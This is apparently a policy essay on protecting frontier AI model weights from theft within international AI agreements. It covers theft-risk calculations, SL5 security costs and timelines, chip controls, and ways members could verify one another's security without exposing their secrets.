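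Helping the weakest member can be in the others' own interest. In the example where one member has a yearly risk of 30 percent, reducing that to 1 percent cuts everyone's yearly risk by about 26 percentage points. No member could achieve that reduction by spending on its own security.

The help would probably have to include secrets as well as money. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that companies aiming for SL4 or SL5 may need advice and support from their own state's intelligence agencies. A member with weak agencies would need help from another member's. Rivals would have reason to refuse. The IFP essay notes that the US government has been unwilling to share some of its anti-tampering technology even with American industry, so it seems unlikely to share it with China. A power that helped a rival would also be fixing weaknesses that its own spies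 exploit.

Members could also store the weights in fewer places. If three of ten members held the weights, each with a 1 percent yearly risk of theft, their joint risk would be about 3 percent. If all ten held them, each would have to reduce its risk to 0.3 percent to match that. The seven members without the weights could use the models remotely, through a connection that returns answers but never the weights. They would depend on the three hosts, which could cut them off. Countries that already dislike relying on American companies would want guarantees of access, and perhaps a say in who the hosts are.

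### What the proposals require

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, anyone with more AI chips in one place than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement's nonproliferation measures, which are mainly for states that haven't joined, start with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If these failed, members would turn to diplomacy and sanctions, and eventually could disrupt a nonmember's project by other means. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country or hold back the ones that refused.

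The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It has much the same structure. Members would have 120 days to move their larger clusters of chips into sites declared to a new international agency, which could order them to merge those sites further. This is meant to make monitoring possible, but it would also leave fewer sites to break into. Non-members would be refused AI chips by default. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a non-member's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence.

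The draft's articles on training, chips and research set no standard for how well members must guard the weights they already have. They do impose duties of secrecy on the agency, which makes some sense because it could ask for copies of any model trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and so become another holder of weights. If each of ten members had a 1 percent yearly risk of theft and the agency had a 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 14 percent, compared with 10 percent for the members alone. That increase overstates the extra danger, because the agency would only have copies of models under the cap, and the best models from before the treaty would stay with the members.

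*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies more on threats than on promises. They expect major powers to deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They also want states to track chips and secure weights, chiefly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. These aims partly conflict, because a state has to see into a rival's project to know when to sabotage it, and security strong enough to shut out every spy would make that harder.

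In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the deal between the United States and China includes protecting model weights from theft by states. Its supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, lists weight security "robust against nation-state adversaries" among the basic requirements. The AI Futures Project wants this security because leaked weights would speed up secret projects and make misuse easier. It doesn't think a leak would necessarily be fatal, but it expects such security to become necessary once models match top human experts.

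The supplement also describes how this might work. Research data centres would keep weights in a database that no human can view directly. Everything leaving a centre would share a connection of about one megabyte per second, and the public would get a copy of all of it. A thief using the whole connection would need about 12 days to get a terabyte of weights out, and a thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of the traffic would need more than three years. The weak point is likely to be the much faster link that carries finished weights from the research centres to the data centres that serve customers.

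IFP proposes a domestic American plan that doesn't depend on an agreement. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, it recommends that the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the government's AI testing body) write consensus guidelines for protecting weights, especially at SL4 and SL5. They would then test the guidelines in a government facility, where companies could move their most sensitive models in an emergency. The stated aim is to keep China from quickly erasing the American lead. The report also suggests discussing risk management and verification technology in the talks with Beijing. It doesn't list weight security as a subject for those talks, although each country has an interest in how well the other guards its models.

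### The price and date of SL5

Estimates of what SL5 would cost differ by a factor of a hundred or so, mostly because they are for different buildings.

The cheapest kind of secure data centre only runs models that have already been trained. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that such a centre could be built to SL5 today with proven technology. According to IFP, RAND prices a proof of concept at $37–50 million and an enterprise-scale version at $277–345 million. RAND is highly confident that the design would keep weights secret and unaltered for five years. Its judgement two years earlier that nobody could yet reach SL5 applied to AI developers in general, who also have to train models and do research.

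The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, about the same as the cost of a large secure centre to hold such models. Ten members could have one centre each for around $3 billion. If nine members split the cost of the tenth's centre, each would pay less than $40 million.

These centres are inconvenient, though, because they have few outside connections, their software is fixed, and hardly anyone may enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves its best model to the public from dozens of ordinary data centres would still have dozens of weak points. It would have to withdraw the model from most of them or secure them all.

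The IFP essay estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars to build. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as the US Department of Energy runs its national laboratories. The essay describes a national effort over two to three years, starting with small pilots that run models but don't train them from scratch.

The most detailed technical plan so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), is meant to withstand an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A developer following it would cut its research network off from all outside networks and keep model weights in enclaves inside that network, each in a single building.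 A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth would stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence failed.

The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues say developers need to start now, because buildings and hardware take years to plan. Today's AI chips still have security gaps. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to keep their memory private, and their makers' security claims don't cover physical attacks. Developers can influence a chip's design only before it is finished.

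Even starting promptly might not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against a top state. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology says that, on the present course, SL5 will probably arrive after AI has begun to automate AI research. That would be too late to protect the models most likely to let a thief overtake its victims.

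An agreement might make SL5 easier to reach. Many of the draft standard's most awkward requirements apply to training, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that their limits on moving data might rule out training a model across several sites. Those limits would matter little to members that had stopped large training runs. They would still need a safe place to store and run existing models, which is closer to the $300 million building than to the one costing tens of billions.

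Members would also need a security standard that all of them could accept. The draft builds on rules written by American government bodies, including the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. China might adopt equivalent protections, but it would hardly accept an American spy agency's rules as the test of its compliance.

### Measures other than security

Good security weakens premise 1, that outsiders can get the weights. Other measures would help an agreement survive a theft or give outsiders less reason to attempt one.

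| Measure | Premise it weakens | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum security, help for weak members, fewer sites | 1: outsiders can obtain the weights | One careless holder is enough |
| A cap on training | 2: the weights bring parity or beyond | Models from before the cap still exist |
| Tracking chips and denying them to outsiders | 2 | A thief needs few chips to run one model |
| Publishing research methods | 1, by reducing the motive to steal | Helps a thief improve what it steals |
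| Early detection and a right to resume training | 3: a member ends up worse off than if it had refused | Members have to notice the theft |

A cap limits what there is to steal. It helps most if it takes effect before any model can carry out research by itself, because a thief would then have to do its own research to overtake the members. The treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It would also bar members from adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing model, so their old frontier models would improve little. But those models could still be stolen, since the cap by itself does not protect them.

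Chip controls limit what a thief can do with a stolen model. If an outsider stole a model of about a terabyte and could gather only 16 H100s, the chips would have just enough memory to hold it, so the outsider could run the model, but not many copies of it. If the chips ran at half their top speed, 10²³ FLOP of further training would take about five months, and 10²⁴ would take four years. A spy agency or a terrorist group might be content with running the model. A state that wanted to overtake the members would need thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide, but the controls don't help against an outsider that already owns that many.

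Sharing research methods is the most unusual of these measures, because it benefits outsiders without requiring anything in return. Plan A would publish nearly all algorithms, code and documentation but keep model weights secret. Outsiders would then have no reason to steal the published methods, and those with enough chips could use them to train good models themselves. Companies would also have less reason to race, since competitors would see each improvement immediately.

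The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak: about 67 percent if members published almost everything, 47 percent if researchers worked inside a guarded boundary but could go home, and 14 percent if they could neither leave nor send information out. The AI Futures Project says its own members aren't security experts and would like better forecasts. If these guesses are about right, publishing almost everything would leak only about 20 percentage points more than the much stricter system in which researchers can still go home. RAND's work on algorithmic insights gives a slightly more hopeful assessment of the lower levels of protection, whose measures many frontier developers may already have in place.

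The drawback of publishing methods is that a thief who steals the weights then needs only chips. Plan A mainly addresses this by slowing the discovery of new methods, so that there is less to leak. A version of the plan that published methods without slowing research or controlling chips would strengthen premise 2.

These measures can weaken premise 4 only indirectly. A government will fear theft less only if it believes that the other members are guarding their weights, so it will want some way to check.

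### Distillation and independent work

Securing a model's weights doesn't prevent outsiders from distilling the model or training their own. IFP points out that chip controls also help against distillation, because a country with few chips can only train small models, and a small model learns less from a much larger one.

Independent work is the bigger problem in the long run, because once members have stopped, an outsider can't overtake them by distilling their models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. IFP thinks training efficiency may be rising tenfold a year or more, which would shorten that to two years or less. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a simple economic model to show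 that as the cost of reproducing a capability drops, more actors find it worth having, and the gap widens between those who want it and those the rules allow to have it.

So security delays outsiders, probably by a few years at most unless the agreement also slows research. That delay is still useful to a government deciding whether to join. If theft were ruled out, members would have most of the couple of years that outsiders need to catch up on their own, and could use that time to bring them into the agreement, cut off their chips or prepare for them. Members would still fear outsiders in general, but the risk of theft would not add much to that fear.

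### A leader that feels safe

Strong security increases the reward for racing, which would tempt members of an agreement to train models in secret. An agreement that requires members to protect model weights therefore also needs a rule on checking their training.

A leading state whose models can't be stolen might decide that it doesn't need an agreement, because it could rely on its lead whether or not it chose to slow down. IFP recommends combining secure weights with tighter chip controls and defences against distillation. In the best case, these measures might extend the American lead to more than two years. IFP says this would give the United States more time and more leverage in negotiations, but it could also give a president less reason to negotiate.

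The earlier example, in which joining was worth 1.6 and racing 1.5 at a 50 percent chance of theft, suggests how strong this effect would have to be. Cutting the chance of theft to 10 percent raises the value of joining to 2.88 and that of racing only to 1.9, so better security makes this state more willing to join. But if security also makes the state more confident of winning, so that racing is worth 3 before theft instead of 2, the state refuses to join. A country already behind would not gain that confidence, so the worry is mostly about the United States.

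IFP reasonably replies that even a two-year lead will end, because efficient training methods will eventually let many developers build AI with dangerous capabilities, and that an accident in one country can harm others. A leader that believed this would still want an agreement, but it might not ask for one until its lead began to shrink, when it would have less to offer.

The order of events may therefore matter a great deal. If the United States reaches SL5 before negotiating, it might lose interest, and China would have less reason to trust it. The Task Force's plan to prepare SL5 in advance and activate it within six months suggests an alternative. Both countries could build the secure facilities now, at their own pace, and move their best models into them when they sign an agreement.

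## Checking a member's security without exposing its secrets

A government that has promised to guard its models well still has to convince the other members that it does. It could let them inspect its data centres, but what they learn about how the weights are protected would also be useful to a thief. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control in general.

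### The least and the most that a state can show

Coe and Vaynman ask why agreements to limit arms are rare, since arms are expensive and rivals should often both gain from limiting them. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state can remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors. In their model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was arming, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

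In the model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter the first state from cheating, but reveal little enough that the second would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. The main results also hold when both states can arm.

Let τ be the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm in a given period, λ the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k its cost. G is how much better off the state is if it succeeds than if the agreement collapses, and S is the most that the other state can offer it for complying. Leaving out the discount for delay, monitoring deters cheating if

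[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain. With the invented values λ = 0.2, S = 5, G = 20 and k = 1, τ must be at least 0.5. If G rises to 25, τ must be at least 0.75. Protecting the inspected state's secrets puts an upper limit on τ, and if this limit is below the minimum, no level of inspection can both deter cheating and protect those secrets.

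The upper limit on inspection depends on what else the inspectors would see. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspections could also have exposed Saddam Hussein's personal security, because the office that hid the programmes ran it too, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took his obstruction as evidence of weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

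During the INF Treaty talks, American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

Inspection can also reveal weakness. Britain resisted it between the world wars partly because inspectors would have seen that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and France might then have stopped believing in British protection. A member with badly guarded data centres would have a similar reason to refuse inspectors, even though it is the member the others most need to inspect.

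These cases make it hard to treat a state's refusal of inspectors as proof of cheating. The trade-off may not be the main obstacle everywhere, though, since a state may refuse limits simply because it wants to win an arms race.

### A data centre that holds frontier weights

Suppose country A keeps its best model in one building, and country B wants to check that A guards it well. B would want evidence that there are no undeclared copies, only a few vetted people can reach the weights, nobody has altered the hardware, and little data can leave. To show this, A has to reveal where the building is, how it is laid out and how its network connects to the outside. B would also learn from staff interviews whom it might try to recruit. B could use all this to steal the model, or an outsider could steal B's inspection reports. In an agreement with ten members, nine foreign governments might hold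 a description of each member's defences.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets to be severe when other secrets are close to what inspectors need to see. Here inspectors need to see the defences themselves, so the trade-off is about as severe as it could be. But the temptation to cheat is probably smaller than under a cap on training, because a member that neglects its security saves money and time but gains no weapon and puts its own model at risk. Its partners can therefore accept a lower chance of catching it.

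The numbers in this table are invented.

| What A opens to B | Chance that B notices neglect | Added yearly risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Written declarations | 20% | 0.1 points |
| Visits to declared buildings | 60% | 0.5 points |
| Visits, design documents and staff interviews | 90% | 3 points |

If B needs at least a 50 percent chance of noticing neglect, and A will accept at most one extra percentage point of risk, visits satisfy both. If B needs a 75 percent chance, no method in the table satisfies both. A better method would raise B's chance of noticing neglect without raising A's risk.

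### Ways to reveal less

A neutral inspectorate could visit each member and tell the others only whether that member was following the rules. In principle, this removes the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets. But members would have to trust the inspectors to report violations and keep everything else secret. Coe and Vaynman warn that a rival might plant spies among the inspectors, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

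*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI inspectors should find it easier than Cold War inspectors did to avoid learning secrets. Someone walking through a data centre sees little beyond the layout, equipment and cabling. That is reassuring for a cap on training but less so for a security rule, because knowing the layout and cabling could help a thief. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI chips away from military equipment, so that inspectors of one don't see the other. There are too many chips for inspectors to keep re-examining them all, so they would check everything once and return for repairs, random checks and challenges from other members.

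Some checks require no access to the model. Data on a country's electricity supply can help expose an undeclared data centre, though they reveal little about what its chips are computing. Very detailed power readings from the chips could leak information about the model, but Harack and colleagues think aggregated readings avoid this danger.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see promise in slowing the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another, but their outside link would be only fast enough to send text answers. The group could serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run spread over many sites. Inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the code. The draft SL5 standard also calls for a slow link, so one inspection could cover both the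 cap and part of the security rule.

Other proposals rely on hardware that reports only agreed facts. Harack and colleagues say that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) and other work judged verification of AI agreements politically infeasible without considering methods that protect privacy. Their own four-step scheme uses cryptographic commitments, which are short strings computed from files. A commitment doesn't reveal the file, but it lets anyone who later receives the file confirm that it hasn't changed.

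1. Hardware in a member's data centre issues commitments for the code and data it uses.
2. The member later sends the encrypted data to a test facility that it and its partners have both inspected.
3. The facility confirms that the data match the commitments and checks them against the rules.
4. Only the result leaves, for example that a training run stayed under the cap.

Two kinds of hardware could carry out the first step. Confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips, hides code and data even from whoever operates the computer. Alternatively, a separate device on the network could record the traffic passing through it. Such a device can be much simpler than an AI chip, so rivals could inspect it or build it together. Nobody knows how to examine every part of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival could never be sure that a finished chip had no hidden functions.

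The test facility would ideally stand in a neutral country. The members would build it to a common design and run it jointly, and each might keep the right to wipe the facility's memory during an attack. Rivals would know the design, so the facility's security couldn't depend on keeping it secret. Harack and colleagues suggest developing such systems openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also note that American and Soviet teams worked together on tools for nuclear verification. But members would send the facility some of their most valuable data, possibly including model weights, which would make it another target for theft.

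If the automatic tests gave an unclear answer, human experts could examine the data inside the facility and send out a single yes or no. Operators can wipe a computer's memory afterwards, but the experts would remember what they saw. Harack and colleagues consider making the experts live in isolation for years, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

### How long the methods would take

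The estimates in the table come from Scher and Thiergart and from Harack and colleagues, so they describe the situation in late 2024 and 2025. The estimates assume that governments make a serious effort.

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Possible at once, if states allow access |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Likely needs only minor changes to existing technology |
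| Confidential computing | Available on some chips, but may not withstand a state's attack |
| Recording devices on the network | Perhaps several months to build and install; cost and difficulty at scale unknown |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version |
| New functions inside AI chips | Several years before enough chips have them |
| Neutral test facility | Construction could start now, but no publicly known design is secure enough |

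Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of intense work. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research, and they call computing facilities that rivals both trust "a tall order". Harack and colleagues are also unsure that such a facility can be secured, and much of their scheme fails if it can't, so the two reports disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

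Scher and Thiergart are still hopeful, since states can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. That works better for a cap on training than for a security rule, where a potential thief learns more from any extra access. A security rule therefore depends more on the methods that aren't ready.

Checking also creates new ways to attack a data centre, because information about compliance has to flow out of it almost continuously. Harack and colleagues think the extra scrutiny might still leave the data centre safer overall. That seems plausible for a member that had neglected its security, but less so for one that already guarded its models well.

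### Proving that nobody has copied a model

Because chips can be counted, inspectors can use them to check whether a member is keeping to a cap. If they know how many chips the member has and can account for most of the chips' working time, they can show that too little time remains for a forbidden training run. The sooner they can do this the better, because hidden progress undermines efforts to pace AI development.

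The lower the cap on training compute, the more of a data centre's computing time inspectors must account for. Training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at half their top speed. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of that time to rule out such a run. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the share falls to about 37 percent.

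Counting can't reveal a theft of model weights, because the owner still has them afterward. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to demonstrate credibly that nobody has copied a piece of data. Inspectors can confirm that a country's security works today, but not that it has always worked, and they can establish very little about the time before monitoring began. A country that moved its best model into a perfectly secure facility on the day it signed might be protecting a model that an outsider already had.

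If a model has a 5 percent chance of being stolen each year and monitoring catches half of all thefts, then after ten years without an alarm there is still about a 23 percent chance that someone has stolen it. Without monitoring, the chance would be 40 percent. Monitoring therefore provides some reassurance, but most of the benefit of a security rule has to come from making theft less likely.

Members could instead try to make a stolen copy useless. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that encrypts weights whenever they leave a data centre, using one key from the owner and another from its partner. A thief who copied the encrypted file would need both keys to read it. Both sides can examine this equipment, so they don't have to rely on the unprovable claim that no copy exists. But the hardware protects only weights that leave by the expected route, and the partner could refuse to release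 its key, a power that a government might not want a rival to have over its best model.

### Spies who reassure

Intelligence services can do some of the inspectors' work. The Washington and London naval treaties between the wars limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build and usually stood in the open, so the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear about a new one. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies, where spies found it harder to tell military preparations from civilian factories and conscripts. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the later SALT I talks succeeded because satellites had made missiles easier to monitor.

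Rivals' ability to observe each other can make an agreement possible, and a country that blocked all foreign intelligence might find its partners less willing to sign. AI is more like aircraft than battleships, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. Satellites can show roughly how large a data centre is, and spies can check whether a government has declared all its sites. Harack and colleagues doubt that intelligence alone would give even the great powers a reliable view of each other's computing.

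A spy checking compliance with the naval treaties could count battleships but not steal them, whereas a spy who can see inside a developer's network may be able to copy the model. Security strong enough to stop thieves working for outsiders would also stop spies working for other members. As members' security improved, they would have to rely more on agreed inspections and on what they could see from outside.

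Spying on the outsider wouldn't expose a member's secrets. If a theft left no trace in the victim's data centre, the first sign might be an intercepted message about a model that the outsider couldn't have trained itself. That warning could let members resume training before the thief overtook them. But a government might say nothing to protect its source. If it reported the theft without sharing the evidence, its partners would have to decide whether it had really discovered one or just wanted a way out of the cap.
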